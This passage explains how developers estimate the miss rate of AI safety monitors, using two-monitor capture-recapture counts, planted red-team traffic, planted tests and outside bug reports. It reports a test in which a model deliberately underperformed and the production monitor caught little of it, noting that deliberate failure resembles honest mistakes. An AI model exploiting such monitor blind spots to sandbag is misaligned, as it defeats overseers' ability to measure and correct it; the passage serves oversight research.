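Two monitors can also be used to estimate how many unsafe outputs both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose reviewers confirm that monitor A flagged 80 unsafe outputs and monitor B flagged 60, including 48 flagged by both. B caught 48 of A's 80, or 60%. If B caught 60% of all unsafe outputs, the total is 100. The monitors found 92 between them, so both missed eight. The calculation assumes that the monitors fail independently. If there are another 50 unsafe outputs of a kind that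 neither monitor can detect, the estimate is still eight, but the true number is 58.

Planted test cases avoid this problem because the tester knows how many there are. OpenAI sent two days of red-teaming traffic for ChatGPT Agent through its normal enforcement process. Every red-teamer active in that period reached the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The test showed that the whole process worked, including the human part, but people who spend two days attacking a system are easier to notice than someone who asks two harmful questions.

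Results on planted cases also depend on the kind of misbehaviour. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra attacked a decoy system when told to, and a monitor that read the full record caught every successful attack. In another, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose. The first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of this on a multiple-choice test and less than half of it on coding tasks. Deliberate failure can look just like an honest mistake. An operator who had planted only attacks would have greatly overestimated how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. Planted cases also can't measure how well a monitor detects harms that nobody has thought to plant.

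Outside reports can reveal such harms. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit techniques that they think get past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI runs a similar programme for biological risks and also watches social media for techniques shared there. When OpenAI receives a report, its staff check whether the monitors missed the attack and then correct the monitors.

A confirmed report proves that a miss occurred, but the number of reports is a poor guide to how many other misses there were, because it depends on who is looking and what they gain by reporting. Victims of a scam may complain, and researchers may want a bounty, but someone who has obtained dangerous instructions from a model has good reason to keep quiet.
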